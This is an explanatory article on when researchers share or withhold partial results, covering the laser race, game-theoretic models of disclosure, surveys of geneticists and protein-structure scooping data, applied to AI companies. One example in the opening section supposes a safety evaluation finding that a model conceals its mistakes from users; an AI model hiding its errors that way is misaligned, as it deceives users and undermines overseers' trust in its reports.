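# Incentives to disclose or withhold partial research results in AI development

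## What counts as a partial result, and the ways to share or withhold one

A partial result is a research finding that is useful in itself and is also a step towards a larger result that nobody has yet reached. Researchers can share it immediately, which earns them credit for the step and lets others build on it, or withhold it and try to reach the larger result first. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have long studied this choice in the natural sciences. University groups, companies and governments now face it in artificial intelligence (AI), where they work on many of the same problems and one improvement in how a model learns can be worth a great deal of money.

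Disclosure means sharing a result with people outside the group that found it, or telling them only that it exists. Withholding means keeping a finished result from others, for a time or for good. A team is withholding if it waits after it has checked its figures, but not while it is still checking them.

### From an idea to a final result

In *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, the philosopher of science Boyer (2013) sets three conditions for a partial result. First, when scientists reach it, they already intend to go on to a further result. Second, they expect the first result to help greatly in reaching the further one. Third, it does help greatly, meaning that the further result would have taken many more hours of work without it.

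Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, was not a partial result in this sense. It later helped him towards the general theory, but in 1905 he thought the work complete, and he saw only in 1907 that gravitation needed a new theory. Alain Aspect's experiments on quantum entanglement did produce partial results. Aspect described the final experiment in a 1976 paper, and his group then published measurements from increasingly refined set-ups in several papers in 1981 and 1982. The distinction matters because a researcher who sees no further step has no reason to hesitate over publishing.

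Boyer adds that a result must be big enough for a journal to accept. That requirement suits physics better than AI. Usefulness is the better test in AI, because a few lines of code or a well-chosen setting may save a company millions of dollars yet be too small to publish as a paper.

An AI team has a partial result if it finds that a change to its training method makes small models learn a third faster but does not yet know whether the change works on large ones. If the change also works at full size, the team has a final result, at least for the goal it set itself. If the change stops helping above a certain size, the team has a negative result. Knowing this would save rivals time, though the team can expect little fame for finding it. A safety evaluation showing that a model conceals its mistakes from users is also a partial result if nobody knows what in the training caused it. The warning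 is already useful, but the larger result would be the cause and a remedy. A hunch that some other kind of data might help, with no experiment behind it, is only a research direction because nobody can check it yet.

### Credit for being first and the duty to share

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to. One is "communism", meaning common ownership. Under this norm, scientific findings grow out of many people's work and belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only a right to recognition and esteem. Merton wrote that secrecy "is the antithesis of this norm" and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Other scientists admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his silence, even though he had no ulterior motive.

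Recognition depends on a second convention, the priority rule, which gives credit only to whoever first makes a result public, even if others follow soon after. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) repeats the French scientist François Arago's remark that "'about the same time' proves nothing". This is why researchers fear scooping, in which a rival publishes a result they were about to publish.

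Self-interest and the duty to share both favor publishing a final result quickly, because a discoverer who withholds it gains nothing and may lose the credit. Publishing a partial result, however, gives every competitor the starting point for the next step. The research community doesn't want a second team to spend a year on a step that somebody has already taken, but the holder of the result may be happy to let them.

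Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, calls the priority rule "a powerful disincentive" to sharing between research programmes with the same goal. On his account, every scientist does better if all share than if none do, but each does better still by withholding while others share, so the norm of sharing works like a contract that all have reason to sign. Heesen disputes that a contract is needed, because a scientist who cares only about credit will publish an intermediate step if it earns enough credit of its own. Whether a contract is needed therefore depends on how much credit a step earns, which varies a good deal between projects.

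### Schawlow and Townes in 1958

Both Boyer and Heesen take their main example from the history of the laser. A laser makes a narrow beam of light of a single wavelength by stimulating atoms to emit it. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had already built the maser, a device that did the same with microwaves. According to *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg 1988), Townes wrote down his first ideas for a version using light in September 1957. The next month he began to work on them with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Townes was a consultant. At that point they had a research direction. By the following summer they had calculated that the power needed was not impractically large, and had designed a long, narrow cavity with mirrors at both ends to select the beam. Other physicists had thought of one or another of these points, but Schawlow and Townes put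 them together and did the calculations.

Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had not yet built a laser, but intended to, when they sent their paper to the *Physical Review* in August 1958. Bell's parent company, AT&T, had already filed a patent application. The journal published the paper in December.

They gained a good deal by it. The patent office granted the Schawlow–Townes patent in March 1960, before anyone had a working laser, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Masers and Lasers, 1951-1960*. Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had written down a similar design in November 1957 but didn't apply for patents until April 1959. Gould went to court, and the dispute lasted about thirty years. According to *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, by three Bell Labs veterans (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010), the basic claim of the Schawlow–Townes patent survived, while Gould eventually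 won a lucrative patent on a laser amplifier.

The drawback of publishing the laser paper was that it attracted competitors. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Townes recalled having no rivals while working on the maser, whereas after the laser paper "everybody jumped in". Teams at half a dozen laboratories set out to build a laser, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*. At IBM, the head of one physics group turned it towards lasers after reading the paper. Theodore Maiman, at the Hughes Research Laboratories in California, got the first laser working on 16 May 1960, using a rod of pink ruby and a flash lamp.

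Boyer overstates the case in concluding that publication "certainly prevented" Schawlow and Townes from building the first laser, because other things also stood in their way. The potassium vapour that Townes's students were using at Columbia attacked the seals of its glass tubes, and Townes had by then taken a job in Washington. Schawlow had publicly ruled out pink ruby, partly because another laboratory had wrongly reported that ruby gave back only about 1% of the light it absorbed. Gould had an independent design, which he took to an employer, the military contractor TRG, in the autumn of 1958. Silence would probably have kept IBM and some others out of the race for a while, but it would not have solved the problem with the potassium tubes. The early paper was clearly good for everyone else, since Bromberg counts five different working lasers by the end of 1960.

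Maiman, too, had a partial result, the finding that ruby was far more efficient than the 1% figure implied. Maiman published it in June 1960, then worried that it might lead others to the ruby laser. But when Maiman submitted the report of the laser itself, *Physical Review Letters* rejected it. According to Townes in *The first laser*, one of the journal's editors later explained that the report had looked like more of the same after the June article. Maiman then had to turn to *Nature*, which printed a short version in August. Publishing a partial result can therefore hurt its author even if no rival uses it.

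### Between full publication and silence

Schawlow and Townes combined a patent with a paper, which is one of several options between telling everything and telling nothing. These options differ in what outsiders learn and what the discoverer can claim afterwards.

| Option | What others learn | What the discoverer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Journal publication | The whole result, after months of review | Full credit for the step, but little or no lead on the next one |
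| Preprint (a paper released before review) | The whole result, at once | Credit from the date of release, if the result holds up |
| Announcement without details | That the result exists, and often a hint of the method | Credit if the details later bear it out; until then, doubt |
| Dated sealed deposit | Nothing until the discoverer opens it | Proof of having had the result by that date |
| Private sharing | Everything, but only for a chosen few | Whatever the recipients will vouch for |
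| Patent filing | Nothing at first; the method once the patent office publishes it | If the office grants the patent, a right to stop others using the invention for some years |
| Trade secret (information with commercial value that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential) | Nothing, unless it leaks or they work it out | A commercial lead, but no credit and no claim against an independent discoverer |

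Bell filed for a patent before publishing, and the order can matter because in many countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to a patent.

Researchers often share results privately to recruit help. In October 1958, two months before the laser paper came out, a manager at Bell sent a copy to the Oxford physicist John Sanders and invited him to join the work, and Sanders accepted. Private sharing can also alert a competitor. When Townes asked Gould for information about a lamp in October 1957, Gould guessed what Townes was pursuing, became alarmed, and had a notebook of laser designs notarised within weeks.

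Gould's notebook was a form of dated deposit, a much older idea. In 1610 Galileo used an anagram to report a strange sighting of Saturn, which was in fact the first glimpse of its rings. Anyone could later confirm that he had seen it by then, and no rival could use the observation in the meantime. Today a researcher can do the same with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The researcher publishes the code now and the file later, and readers check that the two match. But a deposit does not make the result public, which is what earns credit under the priority rule, and Gould spent decades in court even though he could prove an early date.

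Delay of this kind can have motives other than keeping a lead. *From ciphers to confidentiality* argues that much apparent secrecy among scientists and inventors is self-defence during publication. They fear direct competitors, but also the referee who reads the manuscript or the patent clerk who handles the application.

Announcing a result without details can still help competitors reproduce it. Hughes presented Maiman's laser at a press conference on 7 July 1960, a month before any paper appeared. Some researchers at Bell did not believe it. To check, one of them, Donald Nelson, ordered a flash lamp like the one in the newspaper photograph. The photograph showed a different lamp and a different ruby from those Maiman had used, but the Bell group still had a working ruby laser by the start of August. When the group published a fuller account in October, some scientists initially thought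 Bell had built the first laser.

### Whose gains and losses

For an academic, credit is most of the reward because it leads to appointments and grants. A doctoral student in machine learning who finds the training change described above may need to publish a paper on it to get a job, and their university will rarely object.

Researchers in companies often want the same credit, but their employer decides what they may publish and usually owns the patent. The two sides can agree, as when Hughes's managers pressed Maiman to publish because they feared Columbia would scoop the company. Researcher and employer can also disagree, most obviously when the researcher wants credit for a method the employer sells.

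Companies earn money from products and patents, so a head start is worth money to them, but this does not always make them secretive. Bell wanted to use light beams to carry telephone traffic, and still let its scientists publish the principle. The manager who moved IBM's group into lasers hoped the work would build a new laboratory's reputation. A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest current capability, may have similar reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers. It must weigh these against the chance that a competitor will use the method in its next model.

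States also consider security, and one government can want openness and secrecy at the same time. The US Air Force paid for Townes's laser research at Columbia University, while the Defense Department's research agency, which was interested in beam weapons, gave TRG $999,000 for a secret laser programme, though the firm had asked for only $300,000. Gould could not get a security clearance, so he could not work on the project, which had grown out of his notebook.

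Because their rewards differ so much, the student and the company could have the same training trick and reasonably make opposite choices about whether to share it. Which payoffs make early sharing the better choice for whoever has the result?

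## When credit for each step makes early sharing pay

Researchers benefit from sharing a step early when the credit for that step alone makes up for the lead they give away. The credit needed depends on how hard each step is and how able the competitors are. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) worked out the exact condition using a model of a research race in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*.

### A race with two steps

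Two researchers, Ana and Ben, are working separately on a problem that has two steps, p and q. Neither can start q without a solution to p. Each step carries a reward, R_p or R_q, which goes to whoever first publishes a solution. If Ana solves p first, she can publish her solution and collect R_p, but then Ben can start on q as well. Or she can keep her solution secret and start on q while Ben is still working on p.

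How long a step takes depends partly on luck. Banerjee and colleagues assume exponential completion times, so a researcher who hasn't finished after a year is as likely to finish in the next week as they were in the first. A researcher's speed is their ability (a for Ana, b for Ben) multiplied by the ease of the step (s_p or s_q), so doubling either halves the average time. When both are working, Ana's chance of finishing first is her speed divided by the sum of their speeds.

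Suppose Ana has just solved p, and Ben always publishes at once. If Ana publishes too, she has R_p for certain and a chance of a/(a+b) of winning q. Her expected reward is

R_p + R_q·a/(a+b).

If Ana withholds p, she may solve q while Ben is still working on p and collect both rewards. But if Ben solves p and publishes it before she solves q, she loses R_p, and her chance of winning q is still a/(a+b).

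Compared with publishing, then, withholding is a gamble. Ana may gain Ben's expected share of the second reward, R_q·b/(a+b), and she may lose R_p. The odds of gain against loss are her speed on q against his speed on p, or a·s_q to b·s_p. Publishing is at least as good when

b·s_p·R_p ≥ a·s_q·R_q·b/(a+b),

and dividing both sides by b gives

R_p·s_p ≥ R_q·s_q·a/(a+b).

Ana could also wait a week and publish if nothing has happened by then. This is never better than the best of the simpler plans, because with exponentially distributed times, her position after an uneventful week is unchanged.

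Now let p be twice as easy as q, and let q be worth 100. If Ana and Ben are equally able, a/(a+b) is one half, and publishing gives the higher expected reward if R_p is above 25, a quarter of R_q. If p is worth 30, Ana expects 80 from publishing and 76.7 from withholding. If p is worth 20, she expects 70 from publishing and 73.3 from withholding. The table keeps p's value at 20 and varies Ana's ability.

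| Ana's ability | Her chance of solving q before Ben solves p | Expected reward if she publishes p | Expected reward if she withholds p | Publishing pays if R_p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Ben's | 1 in 3 | 70 | 73.3 | 25 |
| One-ninth of Ben's | 1 in 19 | 30 | 15.8 | 5 |
| Nine times Ben's | 9 in 11 | 110 | 114.5 | 45 |

A weaker researcher is more willing to share because secrecy rarely works for them. If Ben is nine times as able as Ana, he would normally win q nine times out of ten, so she could gain 90 by keeping him from it. But she would succeed only once in 19 tries, and the other 18 times she would lose the 20 for p. If Ana is instead nine times as able as Ben, secrecy can gain her only 10, since she would probably win q anyway, but it succeeds 9 times in 11.

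With more than two researchers, a/(a+b) becomes Ana's share of everyone's combined ability. In a field of twenty equally able groups, her share is 5%, so if the steps are equally hard, p needs to earn only a twentieth as much credit as q. With three such groups, it needs to earn a third as much. Openness is therefore more advantageous in crowded fields, while secrecy is most advantageous in fields with a few strong groups. Ana needs to know only roughly what share of the total ability she has, not how able each competitor is.

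The exponential assumption probably makes secrecy look better than it is. Ben may be close to solving p after a year's work, but the formula treats him as if he had just started.

### Rewards in proportion to difficulty

A natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to each step's difficulty, measured by the average time it takes. Then R_p·s_p equals R_q·s_q, and the condition holds for everyone because no researcher's share of the total ability can exceed 100%. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with proportional rewards, publishing immediately is each researcher's best choice if all the others do so. This holds for a problem with any number of steps, even if it branches and researchers can choose among several available steps. No group can gain by sharing its results only among its own members.

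Rewards need not be exactly proportional to the difficulty of each step. If the steps come in a fixed order and two equally able researchers are competing, whoever sets the rewards can misjudge each step's difficulty by up to a third without giving either researcher a reason to withhold results. Branching problems leave less room for error, because each step must then earn at least as much, relative to its difficulty, as any later step that depends on it.

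Early sharing benefits everyone else because the problem gets solved sooner. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able, and either would take six months on average to solve p and a year to solve q. If whoever solves p first publishes it immediately, the whole problem takes them nine months on average. If both keep p secret, it takes eleven. The delay hurts the people waiting for the answer but not Ana and Ben, who each still expect half of the total reward.

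The delay can be much longer if only the last step earns anything, because nobody publishes an earlier one. Banerjee and colleagues consider a long chain of equally hard steps and many equally able researchers. If the researchers share, they all work on one step at a time, whereas without sharing each has to work through the entire chain alone, which increases the expected time by a factor proportional to the number of researchers. Ten researchers facing twenty steps that would each take one person a month would finish in two months on average if they shared. Without sharing, even the first to finish would usually need more than a year.

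These gains are less certain when researchers have different skills. Because everyone knows the same results and sees the same rewards, they tend to work on the same step. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, gives an example in which two scientists can tackle two steps in either order. Each would need six months for the step that suits them and twelve for the other. If both start with their own speciality, they finish on average in seven months. But if one step earns more than twice as much as the other, both start on that one and take an average of eight. Rewards that are good enough to get results published can still lead researchers to work on the wrong step.

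Boyer had independently found a similar threshold with a simpler model. Two equally able scientists have a fixed chance of completing a step in each period, and decide at the start whether to publish each step immediately or everything at the end. If all the steps are equally hard and equally valuable, publishing immediately is better, however many steps there are. With two uneven steps, withholding the first can be better. When research is hard, so that success in any one period is unlikely, a scientist does better to withhold the first step if the second is worth more than about twice as much, or is more than about twice as easy. The sharing condition gives the same figure when abilities are equal, because a/(a+b) is then one half.

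Boyer also conjectures that scientists facing a long series of uneven steps would combine the small ones into bundles of roughly equal value and publish each bundle promptly. Secrecy would then last only as long as it took to complete a bundle. A journal that accepted smaller pieces could shorten it further, but the extra papers would take work to write, review and find.

### A contract to share, or credit alone

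In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens assumes a harsher reward system, in which only the first programme to reach the final goal gets credit. A programme may never reach that goal, and sharing improves each programme's chance of reaching it.

Suppose that two programmes each have an independent 50% chance of ever succeeding, and that learning the other's results would raise this to 70%. If both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Without sharing, each has a 37.5% chance of winning. If both share, each has a 45.5% chance. But a programme that takes the other's results and shares none of its own has a 52.5% chance, and leaves the other with 32.5%. A contract could help by stopping either programme from taking the other's results without sharing its own.

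The example works because sharing helps the two sides equally. If one programme is ahead, sharing its results could let a slower one catch up. The leader might then lose more by giving up its lead than it gained from a better chance of success, in which case it would refuse to sign.

Heesen replies that credit alone can be enough to motivate early sharing, using essentially the same model as Banerjee and colleagues. He assumes that an earlier step earns at least as much credit, relative to its difficulty, as a later one, which he calls Proportional Credit. Under this assumption, it is in a researcher's interest to publish each step as soon as it is done.

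For this to explain why scientists share, a field must also be unable to settle into secrecy instead. Banerjee and colleagues proved that sharing is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. But for more than two researchers, they could rule out other equilibria only if a strong enough group committed to sharing beforehand. Heesen later proved that under Proportional Credit, sharing is the only equilibrium when scientists can't see one another's unpublished results and the steps come in a fixed order. If scientists can see those results, other equilibria exist, but these differ only in what scientists would do in situations that never arise.

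One of Heesen's examples illustrates why secrecy does not last. Two steps are equally hard and worth 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both withhold, the faster scientist expects 27 units and the slower one 5. If both share, they expect 24 and 8. The faster scientist would therefore prefer that both withhold, but the slower one does better by sharing (8.75 instead of 5). Once the slower one shares, the faster one also does better by sharing (24 instead of 23.25).

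The outcome changes if two equally fast scientists can do the second step three times as quickly as the first and still earn 16 for it. If one withholds while the other shares, the one who withholds expects 17 and the one who shares expects 15. Both therefore withhold, although each then expects 16, the same as if both had shared.

Heesen also considers scientists who don't do this arithmetic. They mostly stick to one policy, occasionally try another, and switch if the new one earns them more credit. Under Proportional Credit, they still learn to share and then do so nearly all the time, provided they experiment rarely enough.

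The two accounts predict that different people will object when a scientist withholds a step. If sharing rests on a contract, withholding wrongs the scientist's direct competitors, so they should object. In Heesen's model, those competitors gain on average when a scientist withholds a step that the scientist would have done better to publish. The objections should come instead from scientists working on nearby problems, who have to wait longer for a result they could use.

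Heesen accepts that his explanation has limits, since whoever completes the last step may get an outsized share of the credit, and details too small to publish may earn none. Sharing raw data and experimental methods might still require a contract, unless journals and employers start to give credit for them. His model also leaves out projects that fail, and he does not know whether its result would hold with them included.

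Credit for every step also gives researchers a reason to publish a result before they have checked it properly, and a wrong result could waste more of a rival's time than silence would. Heesen (2025), in *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print*, argues that scientists' rewards favour speed and impact over work that others can reproduce. His example is Fleischmann and Pons's work on cold fusion.

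### Researchers who can leave

All of these models keep every researcher in the race until the end, but *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) lets them leave. Taking part in a step requires an initial investment in equipment or training, and takes time that a researcher could spend on other work. The condition for sharing is similar to the earlier one. Researchers publish at once if the step they have solved is valuable or easy, if their competitors are strong, or if they have few resources. But in this model, publishing also affects who stays for the next step.

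In one example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, are studying how a bacterium spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. Sequencing its genome is worth 60 and explaining the mechanism is worth 30, and the two steps are equally hard. Daniela has resources of 10 and Elton has 6. If both publish the genome as soon as they have it, Elton has a 6 in 16 chance of winning the second step, which is worth 11.25 to him, or about 5.6 after deducting the value of his time. He therefore joins the second step if it costs 5 to start, but leaves it to Daniela if it costs 6.

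If scientists could publish only the complete answer, Elton would stay to the end for a chance at the full reward. Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that this would be better for society, with a value of 55.28 against 51.03 when the researchers publish each step. Their stated inputs do not support this conclusion. Secrecy brings the answer only about 5% sooner on average, which is worth roughly 1 unit to society, while the two researchers' time costs about 3 units more. The example still shows that publishing a step can slow a project by driving away a weaker competitor. Other models reach a similar result through signalling, in which a disclosure convinces a rival that it is too far behind.

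### When most of the profit comes last

The strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to AI development is that a company earns most of its money from the finished model. Publishing an intermediate step may help it recruit researchers, but customers don't pay for the paper. Suppose two equally able companies are trying to build the same valuable system. Being first is worth 100, and publishing a necessary training method is worth 5. If finding the method is as hard as doing the rest of the work, publishing is worthwhile only if its value is more than 50. For a value of 5 to be enough, finding the method would have to be at most a tenth as hard as the remaining work, and then the other company would probably find it soon anyway.

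Heesen's argument for sharing without a contract therefore fails for these companies. This is consistent with his view, since he expects scientists to withhold steps when the last one earns far more than its difficulty warrants.

Secrecy is also safer for companies than for academics. An academic who withholds a step risks losing the credit for it, whereas a company can immediately use a secret method in its own products. If a competitor independently discovers the method, the company loses its lead but can usually keep using it. In LSE's *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen regard commercial research as distinct from academic research and often inferior as a way of gaining knowledge.

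As an article in Nautilus points out, companies can learn and profit from academic findings, but academics often can't learn from companies. A duty to share would correct this, but it might also lead companies to do less research, since they often pay for it because they can keep the profits.

A defender of the models could argue that R_q should be lower than 100 because it should include only the advantage of being first. Several companies sell competing AI systems, and one that finishes second may still earn 80 if the winner earns 100. Being first is then worth only 20, and for equally hard steps, publishing is worthwhile if it earns more than 10. If second place is worth 90, the threshold falls to 5, and the company in the example has nothing to lose by publishing. This argument is good for an ordinary product, but it fails if the first company to reach some level of capability can use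 its system to pull far ahead of the rest.

Only a reward for disclosure counts towards R_p. Revenue from an AI model doesn't count, because customers pay to use the model and the company can sell it without explaining how it was made. This makes it less convincing to reply that AI development has no last stage, even though each model is a step towards the next and earns money along the way.

Even if profits come last, some AI groups can still meet the sharing condition. A university group with 1% of the field's combined ability should publish a step that earns it just 1% as much as an equally hard final result. A company with half of the ability would need the step to earn it 50% as much. The groups least likely to win would therefore do most of the publishing, and the leaders would have the most reason to withhold, which is unfortunate if the leaders also have the most useful results.

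Outsiders could change this by raising the reward for disclosure, such as by running a contest that pays for each step. A contract of the kind Strevens describes would need no such reward, but the leading company would give its competitors more than it received. It might more readily agree to share only results that don't change which company is ahead. Some safety test results may be of this kind, though a test that exposes a model's mistakes can also help a competitor build a better model.

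## What surveys and scooping data show about withholding by scientists

Many scientists withhold results at some point, though few do so routinely, and they more often want to protect a publication than a patent. The evidence comes mostly from surveys of American life scientists, particularly geneticists, who compete for credit and can also patent some of what they find. Records also show what structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, lose when another team publishes first.

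### Refusals and silence in the life sciences

In 2000, Eric Campbell, David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed researchers at the 100 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. They heard from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002).

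Scientists refused about 10% of requests in the same survey, according to Hong and Walsh's *For Money or Glory?* (2008). About half of scientists could still have been refused at least once, because someone who makes six requests, each with a one-in-ten chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Even so, 28% of respondents said that secrecy had kept them from confirming published research, and 21% had abandoned a promising line of work because of it.

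Only about 12% said they had refused a request themselves. A few researchers with popular materials may turn many people away, since those who received many requests were more likely to refuse. Respondents may also forget their own refusals more easily than other people's.

Refusals of this kind concern published work, for which the discoverer already has credit. Partial results are more often unpublished, and survey figures on withholding them vary with the question asked. In American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), about 30% of geneticists said they had withheld unpublished results from other academics at least once in three years. Citing a 2006 paper by Blumenthal and colleagues, HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports 44% for geneticists and 32% for other life scientists.

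These figures probably all come from one survey and so don't independently confirm each other. LabOnline's *Secret science business* describes the sample for the 2006 paper as more than 1,800 life scientists at the same 100 universities. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Campbell's 2002 paper under the federal grant that also paid for the survey in American Scientist. The difference between 30% and 44% therefore more likely reflects what each analysis counted as withholding than a change in behaviour.

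Other surveys produced lower figures. In 1997, Blumenthal and colleagues concluded that withholding was "not a widespread phenomenon" because only 9% of life scientists had refused to share results with other university scientists. But almost 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, 23% had asked for information, data, materials or programming and not received it.

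### Rivalry, effort and patents

In American Scientist's survey, geneticists who withheld unpublished results mostly did so to protect future papers. Protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason for 75% of them, and protecting their own was very important for 67%. Agreements with industry sponsors were very important for only 21%. More than two-thirds considered the extra effort of sharing at least moderately important, and 28% doubted that others would share in return.

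In the models of the previous section, publishing a step takes no effort, and its only drawback is losing the lead. In practice, someone has to tidy the data, write instructions or grow more of a cell line. A scientist who seems secretive may just be busy, and more credit for the step would help only if it made up for this work as well as the lost lead.

The geneticists' principles were also inconsistent. Some 91% agreed, completely or somewhat, that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, while 51% agreed that they should keep their newest findings secret to protect priority, so at least 42% agreed with both. Merton's norm of common ownership evidently has wide support, but many scientists don't think it applies until they have published.

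Commercial interests also matter, though they seem to affect when scientists publish more than whether they are willing to share. Hong and Walsh report that in Blumenthal's 1997 survey, concern about priority was the most common reason for refusing to share, and patents were the most common reason for a long delay in publishing. Researchers who commercialised their work had about two and a half times the odds of refusing. *“Open science” meets commercial realities* quotes an Australian biologist who described a university commercialisation office that wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patent process. Some of the scientists interviewed ignored such offices or worked around them.

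Two studies compare commercial activity and scientific competition as predictors of withholding. Walsh, Cho and Cohen found in 2005 that 18% of requests for research materials failed, and that both factors made failure more likely. Hong and Walsh, who report that result, also analysed a 1998 survey that asked academics how safe they felt discussing their current work with others doing similar research. Worry that a rival would finish first was the best predictor of secrecy, and each step up a four-point scale of worry roughly doubled the odds of a more secretive answer. Having applied for a patent made no measurable difference in the whole sample, although it may have done so among mathematicians and physicists.

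Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, and industry collaboration with less. Hong and Walsh suggest that companies that only fund a project treat the laboratory as a subcontractor, while those that take part in the research also want access to the wider field. Both associations are uncertain, because the one for funding lost statistical significance when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers, and the one for collaboration was weak even before that.

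These results also do not establish that rivalry causes secrecy. Respondents answered the survey only once, so secretive people may worry more about rivals, or working on a popular problem may lead to both worry and secrecy.

### Secrecy from 1966 to 1998

Hong and Walsh also compared the 1998 answers with those from a similar 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. The table shows the share of academics who were at least slightly worried that a rival would finish first, and the share who did not feel safe discussing their current work with everyone in their area.

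| Field | Worried about rivals, 1966 | Worried about rivals, 1998 | Not safe with everyone, 1966 | Not safe with everyone, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| All three | 64% | 74% | 49% | 72% |

The right-hand columns use a broad measure of secrecy, since they include people who felt safe with most colleagues but not all. The 1998 survey also had only about 190 usable answers to this question, compared with more than 1,000 in 1966, and its response rate was 51%, compared with 89%. The rise among biologists is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the smaller changes in the other fields are less certain.

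Rivalry is a plausible explanation for the biologists' answers, because their worry and secrecy rose together, but a poor one for the physicists'. Physicists were no more worried in 1998 than in 1966, yet the share who felt unsafe rose by 16 percentage points. Universities became much more commercial over the same decades, and US universities' patents increased from 434 in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003. This may explain some of the change, but it can't be tested with these data because the 1966 survey included no questions about patents or industry funding.

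### What coming second costs

Scientists often benefit from sharing their work early. In American Scientist's survey, 52% of the geneticists who had shared unpublished work said it had led to collaboration and new publications, and 41% said it had enabled research that would otherwise have been impossible. But 35% said someone had scooped them. The survey's researchers suspect that most of the benefits came from sharing with small groups of trusted colleagues, so scientists who shared with everyone might not do as well.

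A public preprint may be safer than a private conversation because it carries a date. According to *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints*, only about 2% of respondents to a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because they posted a preprint. But the people who most feared this outcome probably never posted one.

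Such surveys measure how often scientists feel scooped, but not what they lose. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates the loss using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Most journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if none does. When two teams deposit the same or a very similar protein before either structure becomes public, each has finished without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects, and counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner.

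In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited nearly the same structure a week later. Irvine published in *Science*. Leiden's structure came out two months later, with a paper in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, Irvine's paper was cited 52 times and Leiden's 39 times.

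Teams that lost a race to publish were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88% of which did. They were also about 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. The winner of a typical race thus received 56% of the pair's citations and the loser 44%, so the race was not winner-take-all. Most of the citation loss came from the decisions of journal editors and reviewers, since the gap between papers in the same journal was only about 4%.

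Over the next five years, the losing scientists' other new work also received 20% fewer citations than the winners' did. The gap was 34% for scientists new to the field.

Some of the winners' extra citations could reflect better teams, since teams from the 50 top-ranked universities won slightly more often. But taking account of the teams' records hardly changed the estimates, and the winning and losing structures were almost equal in quality. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the surveys provide, even though nobody assigned the winners at random.

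Reputation affected a laboratory's share of citations more than publishing first did. When a well-known laboratory competed with a little-known one, the well-known laboratory received 65% of their combined citations if it published first and 54% if it published second. The little-known laboratory received 46% if first and 35% if second. Publishing first therefore raised either laboratory's share by about 11 percentage points, which gives both similar reasons to hurry.

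Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams received 28% fewer citations than the winners. They spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost after depositing, often adding other proteins or explaining how the molecule worked. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, which the winner had just provided. Teams that gave up before depositing don't appear in these figures, so the average loss is probably larger.

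### The penalty scientists expect

Scientists overestimate both how common scooping is and how much it harms the scientists who are scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with data from the archive. Its last column covers only the races most like the imaginary one, in which a paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team learned early that it had lost.

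| | What biologists expected | All projects in the archive | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival publishing first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". The comparison of scooping probabilities is the least reliable, since a biologist may feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with theirs in ways the archive doesn't record. The citation penalty is easier to compare, and biologists expected it to be more than four times the actual loss in similar races.

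Hill and Stein hope that better information would make scientists more open. The models in the previous section suggest that the effect depends on what else sharing brings. If Ana overestimates the value of being first by the same factor for both steps, correcting her would not change her choice, because only the ratio of the two rewards matters.

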